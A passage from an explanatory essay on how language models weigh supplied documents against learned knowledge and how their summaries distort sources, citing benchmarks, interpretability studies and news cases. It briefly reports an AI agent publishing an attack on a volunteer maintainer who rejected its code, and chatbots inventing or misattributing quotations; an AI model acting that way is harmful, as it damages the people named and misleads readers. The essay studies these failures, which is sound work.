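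The evidence is thin. The experiment used two small models, Radmard chose questions that were good at revealing a persona, and the score measures probabilities, not actual advice. The forum LessWrong also rejected Radmard's post under its quality standards for writing about AI. Still, the experiment suggests a possible mechanism for drift. If a model treats its earlier replies as clues to who it is meant to be, a few replies that sound like an ordinary assistant could lead to more replies like them.

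Supplied documents might work in a similar way, since a letter gives far more clues about its writer's character than a series of yes-or-no answers. Radmard proposed free-form text as a next step but did not test it.

Documents could shift the political slant of a model's answers as well as their manner. Suppose an employee asks for a neutral explanation of the bypass, and the search returns ten letters, all opposing it. Under OpenAI's 2026 rules, as Constantin summarises them, the model may take a side when someone asks it to but should otherwise approach questions objectively. So it can report that all ten writers object, but it shouldn't adopt their view or assume the town shares it. Jain and colleagues found that political explanations can lean towards the user's own views, which gives some reason to doubt that models manage this. The employee could check for a similar effect by replacing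 the ten letters with ten in favour and asking again.

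## When does a model override supplied text, and when should it?

A model may have learned in training that a town's true traffic count is 6,000 vehicles a day, and then read 9,000 in the council's leaflet. The order of authority doesn't help it choose between the two numbers, because neither is an instruction.

When the supplied text gives a number, recent models usually repeat it. In tests, they accept a false statement almost every time if nothing in the prompt casts doubt on it. They stick to learned knowledge more often when they know the fact well, when the text is far-fetched, or when the prompt tells them to trust what they know. Researchers disagree about whether models should override supplied text, and the best policy may differ between a traffic count and a resident's opinion.

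### How researchers plant a false answer

Researchers create a knowledge conflict by altering a passage and asking a question about it. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) did this automatically for 99,094 questions. Its program finds the answer in the passage, identifies its type, such as a person, place or date, and replaces it throughout with another of the same type from a bank of 76,953. In one altered passage about Lourdes, the Virgin Mary appears in 1858 to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette. A model that answers "Bernadette" rather than "Kiyomori" has overridden the passage.

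Swaps can leave signs that the text was altered, though. In another passage, the program replaced Chicago with Amritsar, which put the Indian city in Illinois and gave it a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. Even a model that has never learned the right answer might reject that passage because it makes no sense.

Some researchers therefore have a language model write the false passage from scratch. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) used three passages for each of 3,629 questions about news events. One supports the right answer, one supports a planted wrong answer, and one leaves the question open. They also asked the model each question without a passage to find out whether it already knew the answer.

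Swaps work best for facts that fit into a few words. Ju and colleagues' program discarded 43% of its questions, most often because it couldn't match the answer to a name, date or number in the passage. Their collection would therefore never include a condition such as "only if the allotments stay."

### From stubborn models to trusting ones

Early results on how often models override supplied text seem to contradict each other. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, recounts that Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages and found that models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent false passages, and models changed their answers about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to clues that the swaps leave behind. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it directly, and the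 two teams also used models from different years.

Two later tests disagree about what a good answer is, so the same answer could fail one and pass the other. In ClashEval (2024), as Lai and Huang describe it, a model fails if it abandons a correct answer because of a false passage. ClashEval related the outcome to how confident the model had been and how far the passage departed from the truth. FaithEval (2025) includes passages that contradict well-known facts and rewards the model for following them.

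Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. The false text was a single sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In one version, the sentence came directly before the question. In another, the model first answered the question, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. A third version, with 100 of the questions, told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

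| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time. The instruction therefore mattered far more than the choice of model, at least for the first three.

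The first column may overstate how easily the models are misled. Without help, they could answer only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often had no correct answer to displace. That sentence also appeared in the user's message without a source, so a model may have treated it as something the user wanted it to assume.

### What makes a model resist

#### How well it knows the fact

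Once a model had given its own answer, a false sentence was less likely to change that answer if the subject was famous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false answer for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the most famous, with fame measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same drop. When the false sentence came without an earlier answer from the model, fame made hardly any difference for either model.

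Jeripity Venkata thinks that answering first makes the model draw on its learned knowledge. But the answer also becomes part of the prompt, which then contains two conflicting statements. Learned knowledge must still play some part, because famous facts were harder to dislodge than obscure ones.

Lai and Huang found a similar effect with news. In their basic prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer it believed. GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 42.7% of the time for events before its training ended and 92.0% for later events, which its training data could hardly have covered.

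A fact's fame only roughly predicts a model's confidence in it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper, explains that contradictions among training texts can leave a model uncertain, especially about facts that change or that people dispute. For example, a town's traffic count changes with every new survey, so a model may have learned several versions of it.

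#### What the prompt tells it to check

Asking a model to check the passage can backfire, since a well-written false passage can pass a check for consistency. Lai and Huang tried a prompt that told the model to verify whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, and then to use it as the main basis for its answer. For events before the end of training, this prompt raised the rate of planted answers from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini, an older OpenAI model.

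The same prompt also made the models less likely to use true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often. One question asked which caucus Representatives Greene and Gosar had tried to form in April 2021. With the basic prompt, o4-mini correctly answered "America First Caucus" whether the passage was true or false. With the checking prompt, it declined to answer when given the true passage and gave the planted answer, "Freedom First Caucus", when given the false one.

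Giving the passage priority seems to have caused most of the increase in planted answers. On 902 recent questions, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check raised the rate of planted answers in all five models tested. Adding the check lowered the rate somewhat. A different prompt, which warned that the passage might be misleading and put the model's own knowledge first, restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost to planted ones. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, and nobody checked its judgments by hand, but the differences are too large for occasional errors to explain.

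#### How believable the text is

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) varied the plausibility of conflicting passages. One example concerns the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. If a model's own answer is that a boulder made them, a plausible conflicting passage attributes them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party.

In one experiment, GPT-5.2 was told to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge and was given a passage as a distraction. It chose its original answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported that answer, 71.8% when the passage was implausible, and 33.7% when the passage was plausible but supported a different answer. Not every switch was a factual error. The plausible passages came from collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, so a careful person might also have switched.

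Sun and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which the model had to answer only from the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one it agreed with. It overrode the text because it was strange, even though the instructions were clear about which source to use. Jeripity Venkata's models never did this under a similar instruction, perhaps because a one-sentence document leaves nothing to interpret. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to copy out the sentence containing the answer, the conflict made little difference.

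#### How many passages agree

Supplying more passages can make a model rely less on what it learned in training. Jeripity Venkata reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2022 that models given 50 to 100 passages gave a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. When passages disagree, models tend to follow the one that matches what they learned. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* that, for health questions, misleading documents did less harm when the model also received accurate ones.

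Agreement between passages is useful evidence only if the passages are independent. For example, ten letters that copy a misprint about traffic from a leaflet contain no more information about the traffic than the leaflet does.

#### Who seems to have written it

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether a source's name changes the outcome. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about the same invented person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, and the model had to choose between the two versions. Because everything was invented, learned knowledge couldn't decide the matter. The researchers measured how much the probability of version A changed when they named a source for each table:

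$$\text{preference for A's source}=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources named})$$

If a model gives version A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when A comes from a government office and B from a social media user, the score is 0.2. The models generally gave the most weight to government offices, then newspapers, and then individuals, who were either named people or social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 gave both kinds of institution more weight than both kinds of individual. Repeating the version from the lower-ranked source could reverse this order.

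A label can also change which documents a model cites for an answer. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, asked three older models, GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite the ones they used. Each document was labeled "Human" or "LLM", and Abolghasemi sometimes reversed the true label without changing the text.

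All three models cited the relevant document more reliably when it was labeled as human-written. When a language model had rewritten that document, GPT-4 cited it for 64.6% of questions if the label said so and 72.2% if the label falsely named a human author, while the share of correct answers hardly changed, from 74.0% to 74.2%. A council that labels letters as written by residents may get more citations to them, but those citations wouldn't prove that the model relied on the letters more.

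### Copying and recall inside the model

Language models of this kind build each new token in a series of layers, each with two main parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier text to the current position, and some specialise in copying. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time and contribute much of what the model learned in training. Both add their output to the same running vector, which the model finally converts into a score for every possible next token.

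In a much simplified example, a model has just written "The town's daily traffic is", and only two numbers are in the running. The attention heads add 3 points to 9,000, from the leaflet, and 1 point to 6,000. The feed-forward layers add half a point to 9,000 and 3 points to 6,000. The totals are 3.5 and 4. The usual formula for turning scores into probabilities gives

$$P(6{,}000)=\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{3.5}}\approx 0.62$$

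A slightly clearer leaflet or a slightly less familiar town would produce the opposite result. This helps explain how small changes in a prompt can reverse an answer.

ReDeEP, a 2025 study of errors in RAG, looked for this competition in real models. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, the study traced unfaithful answers to two failures: copying heads fail to retain the supplied text while the model writes, and feed-forward layers add so much learned knowledge that it overwrites the text. Jeripity Venkata describes both as causally validated. Causal validation requires researchers to change a component and see whether the answers change, rather than only observe that it is active when an answer goes wrong.

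Attention heads don't divide the work as neatly as the example suggests. Some mostly retrieve learned facts, but their roles aren't fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Altering a single head may therefore not steer a model reliably, and the effects of several alterations don't simply add up. A causal result for one kind of conflict may not hold for another.

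Other researchers look for signs that a model has registered the conflict at all. In *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), a team from Xiamen University and other institutions gave Qwen models statements that matched or contradicted what the models had learned, then compared the resulting vectors at different layers. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the difference between the two sets of vectors was 0.324 at layer 2, 0.232 at layer 8 and 0.655 at layer 32, on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. By the later layers, a small classifier called a probe could tell from the vector whether a statement conflicted with the model's knowledge. Irrelevant text in the prompt made the two kinds of statement harder to tell apart.

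A probe shows that the model contains information about the conflict, but not that it uses this information when it answers. The same team later trained models to attend more to conflicting statements, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on one set of altered passages rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. But the training also taught the model to give the answers in the altered text, so the improvement doesn't prove that ignoring the conflict had caused the earlier mistakes.

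Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *FIDES* that the conflict is concentrated in the few tokens that state the answer, mainly names and numbers. Their method for keeping answers close to the text corrects those tokens most strongly. It largely leaves connecting words alone because the researchers consider them low-risk. That makes sense for questions about dates and places, but the most important words in the resident's note are "only if".

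### Should a model correct its sources?

#### The case for following the text

The first argument for strict reliance is that the user chose the text and can check the answer against it. If an employee asks what traffic figure the leaflet gives and the model answers 6,000 without saying that the leaflet prints a different number, the employee may miss the misprint and send it to every household in town. Ju and colleagues regard this kind of overriding as a failure of RAG's basic promise, and they built their altered passages to train models not to do it.

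Learned knowledge also goes out of date. Without a passage, the models in *FutureBench* correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about recent events. A user who supplies this week's news wants the model to rely on it over an older version of the story.

Yu and colleagues' method doesn't check whether the evidence is right, and they warn that it can faithfully follow wrong evidence.

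#### The case for correcting it

Amirshahi and colleagues show how much a harmful document can reduce a model's accuracy. They tested models on 49 health questions with known answers, using real documents that experts had marked as helpful or harmful. On the 27 questions from a 2021 collection, GPT-5 agreed with the medical evidence 81.6% of the time without any document. That rose to 98.7% with one helpful document and fell to 43.4% with one harmful document. GPT-4.1 fell even further with a harmful document, from 88.9% to 37.7%. Someone who asks whether a treatment works probably wants a correct answer, even if the supplied document is wrong.

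A harmful document lowered GPT-5's score much less on the 22 questions from 2020, from 86.3% to 80.2%. Those questions were about COVID-19, and the researchers suspect that companies had trained their models to resist misinformation about it. The percentages are imprecise with so few questions, but the contrast suggests that resistance depends on the topic.

The user's wording also mattered. When the 2021 questions assumed the wrong answer, GPT-5 scored only 66.7% even without a document, so a model that corrects errors in documents may still accept a false assumption in the user's question.

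A model that always preferred its own knowledge would lose the benefit of helpful documents, which improved GPT-5's answers by 17 points. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that allowed only retrieved evidence with prompts that also let models use their own knowledge. On medical questions, three older models did better when they could use both. On complex ones, the average overlap between Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers and the reference answers rose from 0.176 to 0.357 on a scale from 0 to 1.

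Elchafei and colleagues treat overriding as a major failure and report it in 28.4% of the sub-questions they made from medical questions and 42.3% of those from general ones. But they inferred that a model had ignored good evidence whenever it failed with the evidence alone and succeeded when it could use its own knowledge. The same pattern would appear if the evidence was inadequate and the model correctly filled the gap, which most users would welcome.

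#### Letting the user's purpose decide

In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) argue that no fixed policy can be right, because people want different things from the same text. They gave five open models the same questions and false passages under two instructions. The first was to answer strictly from the passage, so the passage's answer counted as correct. The second was to treat the passage as possibly misleading and put the truth first, so only the true answer counted.

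When the passage was false, the models still gave its answer 57.9% of the time and the true answer only 25.8%. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered 92.8% of the questions in one collection without a passage, but only 36.0% with a false one. Adjusting how the models chose each word raised the overall share of true answers to 58.3%.

Newer commercial models more often follow instructions to use their own knowledge. With such instructions, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer in at most 12% of Jeripity Venkata's cases. GPT-5.2's trouble with plausible passages suggests that longer and more convincing texts are still harder to override.

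Letting the purpose decide seems right to me in principle only if the user states one, and most people simply ask a question.

When no purpose is stated, a model can give both answers. *Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists, among existing approaches, presenting one answer from each source and letting the user choose.

For the leaflet, the reply might be "The leaflet gives 9,000 vehicles a day. I know of a count of 6,000, so this is worth checking against the traffic study." Someone proofreading the leaflet and someone planning a road could both use that answer. If the model's number is wrong, the user still has the leaflet's figure to compare it with.

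### When the author is the authority

Suppose the resident reads the leaflet and writes to the council again.

> Nine thousand vehicles a day come through this town. I would vote for the bypass, but only if the allotments stay.

The resident has no special knowledge of the traffic and is repeating a misprint, but nobody is better placed than the resident to know about the vote. A model that treats both sentences the same way will get one of them wrong.

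A model that relies strictly on the supplied text reports the vote correctly, but it also repeats the misprint to anyone who asks how busy the road is. A model that corrects its sources can fix the number, but it can check the vote only against its assumptions about what residents usually want. If the error in the number leads it to override the vote as well, it will replace good evidence with a stereotype.

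For simple questions, the model can go by the user's purpose. If the user asks "What does this resident think?", the model should report the resident's beliefs, including the mistaken one. If the user asks "How much traffic is there?", it should use the study. But an employee who asks for a summary of the letter for the planning committee needs both the resident's views and the study's findings, so the model has to decide claim by claim.

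Attributing the claim to the resident mostly resolves the conflict between faithfulness and accuracy here. "The resident writes that 9,000 vehicles a day come through the town" is faithful to the letter and also true, because the resident did write that. The model can then add that the study counted 6,000. It shouldn't add that the resident would feel differently about the bypass after seeing the right figure, since nothing in the letter ties the vote to the traffic.

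Even what people write about themselves can be outdated or wrong. People change their minds, so a letter from March may not give the resident's view in May. They also misremember their past views, so an older letter can contradict a claim like "I have always supported the bypass." In that case, the model should report what each letter contains and when the resident wrote it.

None of these experiments tested opinions like the resident's, but they give some idea of when a model is likely to override one. Models mostly follow supplied text about recent events, for which they have no learned answer. They also have no learned answer about how this resident would vote, so they will probably report an ordinary opinion accurately, though they may distort an odd one. If an allotment holder wrote in favour of paving over the allotments, a model might treat the letter as implausible and soften it,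 as GPT-5.2 did with strange passages even when told to rely on them.

Official sources could cause a different problem. Suppose the leaflet also states that all allotment holders back the scheme, but one of them has written to object. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested generally favoured government sources over individuals. That preference is sensible for traffic counts, but it would be a mistake when the question is what the objector thinks. Models might behave differently with a real letter, because the individuals in the experiment were random names attached to tables of facts, not people describing their own views.

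## What changes when a model summarises or quotes a source?

Attributing a claim to an author helps only if the author made that claim. A model can misreport a document even when the user only wants to know what it contains and nothing in the prompt conflicts with the model's learned knowledge.

Many changes are small, such as dropping a "might" or turning a finding about some patients into one about patients in general. Others attribute words to a person who never said or wrote them.

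### Seven changes that are easy to miss

Suppose the council's file on the bypass contains the resident's note, the letter about the husband's plot, the leaflet with its misprint, and a traffic study that includes these two sentences:

> On the two weekdays of our count, most drivers were passing through. A bypass might cut traffic in the High Street by a third.

A model that summarises the file could change it in at least seven ways.

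| Change | In the file | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "I would vote for the bypass, but only if the allotments stay." | The resident would vote for the bypass. |
| Dropped hedge | "A bypass might cut traffic in the High Street by a third." | A bypass will cut traffic in the High Street by a third. |
| Widened claim | "On the two weekdays of our count, most drivers were passing through." | Most drivers are passing through. |
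| Merged speakers | One resident's conditional vote, and another's plea not to build on a plot | Two residents would vote for the bypass if the allotments stay. |
| Wrong attribution | The leaflet's figure of 9,000 vehicles a day | The traffic study counted 9,000 vehicles a day. |
| Invented detail | "I have not read the traffic study." | The resident has not had time to read the traffic study. |
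| Paraphrase in quotation marks | "only if the allotments stay" | The resident wrote, "My support depends on the allotments." |

People often check a summary by picking a statement and looking for it in the source. This is a poor way to catch a dropped condition or hedge, because what remains in the summary is in the source. A checker who finds "I would vote for the bypass" there may not read the rest of the sentence. A widened claim passes because the finding itself is right and people often talk this way. Only someone who asks which drivers, and when, will notice that two weekdays have become every day.

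When a model merges what different speakers said, each part of the result is genuine. A checker who opens the resident's note finds the condition about the allotments and has no reason to open the other letter, whose writer never mentioned voting. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test of news answers by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives a similar example. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as calling US tariffs a "stupid trade war". He said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and the rest probably came from reporters' descriptions of the speech.

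A quotation can match the source word for word and still be credited to the wrong person, so searching the source for the words alone won't catch the error. In another answer, ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair". The page it cited correctly named Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, as the speaker.

Invented details tend to be small and plausible. Many readers would assume that the resident was too busy for the traffic study, so the invented "has not had time" doesn't stand out. But the resident may not care about the study.

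A paraphrase in quotation marks may keep the speaker's meaning, so even a reader who knows the speaker's views can miss the change. The marks also suggest that somebody has checked the words. In an answer about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader on "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". The leader had said "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". The misquotation keeps the sum and the complaint but makes the speaker sound less angry and more formal.

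### Broader conclusions from scientific papers

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models' summaries make broader claims than their sources. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

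A text counted as broad if its results described a whole category without saying how many people or which people the claim applied to ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. Scientists write like this too, so the test is whether the summaries did it more often than the originals. The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which were already broad before being summarised.

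| Model | Broad summaries, simple request | Broad summaries, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |

Telling a model not to introduce any inaccuracies usually made its summaries broader. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest the instruction may backfire in the way that telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, but they haven't tested this. Length could also play a part, because one broad sentence is enough to class a whole summary as broad, and a model that responds to the request by writing more has more chances to include one. Asking the models to work step by step made no significant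 difference overall. Removing most of the randomness in their word choice made broad conclusions much less common.

Broad summaries vary greatly in how much harm they do. One trial found that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain type of extra heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. The change from past to present tense counts as widening the claim, though few readers would object.

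A summary of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide is more worrying. The researchers concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 shortened this to "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A doctor who read only that sentence would miss the doses, the time limit and the lack of effect on body mass index, and would read a safety claim that isn't in the researchers' conclusion. The percentages in the table count the coffee and dulaglutide sentences equally, so they are better evidence of how models tend to phrase summaries than of how often a summary would mislead someone.

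Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. However, ChatGPT-4.5 was newer than ChatGPT-4o and did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 40%, was almost level with ChatGPT-4.5, at 41%. Only ChatGPT-4.5 was significantly broader than the abstracts, but the two results fell just either side of the threshold for significance. The researchers tested their newest models in March 2025, so it would be rash to apply either conclusion to the models of December 2026.

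### What news assistants do with their sources

The assistants in the EBU's test had a messier task because they had to find sources as well as report them. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" With each question, the journalists asked the assistant to use their broadcaster's own reports where possible. They then rated 2,709 answers.

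They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Accuracy problems varied little across the four, from 18% to 22%.

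Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the wording or the speaker. The rate was 4% for Copilot, which used quotations least often, and 20% for Gemini. Perplexity's answer on the Birmingham strike contained three false quotations but counts as one answer with errors.

The 45% includes answers that had no source and answers that were out of date, so it isn't a rate of unfaithfulness. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Faithfulness fails most clearly when an answer contradicts the page it cites. Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited explained the tariffs as a punishment for not stopping fentanyl trafficking. Even in such cases, the model may have had only an extract of the cited page in its prompt.

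Some ratings are also debatable. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT wrote that a French politician lacked "experience", because the source suggested a lack of "preparation". The raters worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, which may have made them strict about such cases, but a quotation that isn't in the source is an error even by a lenient standard.

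The assistants seemed to be improving. When the BBC compared its ratings with those from an earlier round, in December 2024, the share of answers with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37%. Accuracy problems had fallen less, from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough, because the first round used paid versions of some assistants and the samples were small (362 answers and then 237). In the second round, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, both now several generations old.

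### Words that nobody wrote

Newer models still produce false quotations that get published. On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. Shambaugh had rejected code from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written. One of them, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, was a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Ars removed the article the same day, and its editor later apologised to him.

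This was a failure of faithfulness only if the model had the blog post in its prompt. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that it didn't. His site blocks AI programs, so a chatbot that couldn't open the page might have made up something plausible.

Benj Edwards, the reporter responsible, gave a different account, which appears in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. Edwards first tried to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's post with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool refused because the post described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words". The article presented this paraphrase as quotation. Edwards was working with a fever and didn't compare the quotations with the post.

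ChatGPT probably did have the text, since Edwards was describing events at first hand and Shambaugh was guessing. That doesn't show that it was unfaithful. Edwards had asked why another tool had refused the post, and an answer could reasonably include a paraphrase. ChatGPT misrepresented the source if it put the paraphrase in quotation marks, but it may have done nothing wrong if Edwards added the marks later. The statement doesn't establish which happened. Ars fired Edwards, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

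#### A book with 26 of them

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and what people believe, came out in May 2026. Within days, The New York Times reported that it contained invented quotations. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counted 26 faulty quotations. Harbinger (2026), in *Steven Rosenbaum*, puts the number at about 20 and adds that some 30 people had worked on the book without catching them.

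Rosenbaum has described using AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. A false quotation could have entered the book at any of these stages, and the stage determines what kind of failure it was:

- If Rosenbaum asked a chatbot for a good quotation about AI and supplied no text, the chatbot invented one. That is a factual error, but there was no source to be unfaithful to.
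- If a model summarised a document and a line of the summary ended up in quotation marks, the case resembles Edwards's.
- If a model polished a chapter and rewrote a genuine quotation along the way, it changed text that it had in front of it. Rosenbaum believes this happened to some of the quotations, which makes them a problem of editing as much as of summarising.

Replies from the people quoted give some clues to what caused the false quotations. One writer, McIntyre, told The New York Times that the ideas were "concordant with my work" but that one phrase, "societal value", was unfamiliar. This is consistent with a paraphrase put in quotation marks, but a model that had learned about McIntyre's work in training could have written the same thing without any document. *The Wrong Fight over AI and Writing*, in Miller's Book Review, recounts the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's reply that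 the quotations attributed to her "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong", an error that a sound paraphrase would not produce. Without the original chats and drafts, nobody can tell what caused each of the 26, so the book is weak evidence about faithfulness, though it is strong evidence that false quotations get published.

Rosenbaum's explanation of how the errors got through fits the quick check described above. People caught the obvious errors early in the project, such as dead links and false reference numbers. The errors that survived five rounds of editing were those that read well.

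His own article contains a milder example. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the reply as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The words may be exact, but a chatbot's answer isn't a statement by the company that makes it.

#### Working from summaries

According to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), an investigation found false quotations in 15 of the 53 newsletter posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC. Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries and presented as quotations what he "should have presented" as paraphrases.

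If that account is right, the tools had the reports, and this would be the clearest of the three cases. But one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, who wrote the CJR article, rejects the explanation. His writeup of a CJR issue on the future of journalism attributed remarks to eight people, none of whom had said anything of the kind in that issue. A model can't paraphrase a remark that isn't in the document, so either it invented the remarks while summarising, which is a much worse failure than loose wording, or the quotations came from somewhere else.

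*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that even The New York Times, which had exposed Rosenbaum's errors, printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation.

### What it costs the person quoted

A false quotation can damage the person it is attributed to even if its content is harmless. Ars attributed to Shambaugh a sensible warning that inaccurate content about a person "can become part of a persistent public record". He hadn't written it, and its publication added a false quotation to the public record about him. He had already wondered how other AI agents searching the internet would interpret the attack on him, and he took the Ars article as an example of an AI retelling the story with false information.

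The content matters more for an expert. Readers of Rosenbaum's book would have thought that Barrett held views about her own subject that she considers wrong. The person quoted has to do the work of correcting this. The CJR writer spent time looking for the occasion on which the remark might have been made, and a Google AI summary pointed to somebody else's speech.

Errors in summaries can also harm institutions. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a wrongly convicted man was exonerated. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer called the error unfair to the police. Such errors can also harm the source. In a separate BBC survey that the EBU cites, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news outlet less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

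Shambaugh, Barrett and the CJR writer could all answer in public, but if a briefing for the planning committee reports that the resident who wrote to the council supports the bypass unconditionally, the resident may never see it. The councillors have no other record of the resident's views to compare it with, and they could vote before anyone notices the mistake.

### Do people do any better?

Reporters misquoted people long before chatbots existed, and Peters and Chin-Yee cite several studies in which scientists and science journalists often exaggerated findings. Showing that models make mistakes is therefore not enough to show what changes when a model summarises or quotes a source.

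Peters and Chin-Yee directly compared the models' summaries of the 100 medical articles with existing ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which specialists report new research to other doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in these models' summaries as in the specialists'.

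This doesn't mean that the models overgeneralised five times as often. If a share *p* of summaries is broad, the odds are

$$\text{odds}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose 30% of the specialists' summaries were broad. The odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08 for the models, which means about 68% of their summaries would be broad. That is a little more than twice the specialists' share, which is still a large difference.

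The specialists also set a high standard. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press offices and marketing departments have stronger reasons to exaggerate, and a model might compare well with them. The EBU's journalists rated only the assistants' news answers, so we can't tell from their study whether 12% is worse than a reporter would do on a deadline.

The publishing cases are a less clear comparison of people and models, because each false quotation needed both. A model may have produced the words, but an experienced writer published them and editors let them through. The CJR writer complains partly about this. Misattribution is an old fault in journalism, but blaming a chatbot makes it harder than it used to be to hold someone accountable. In the Ars case, the check would have been simple, because Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages long and a search for any of the quoted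 sentences would have found nothing.

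## What happens to a person's text when a model edits it?

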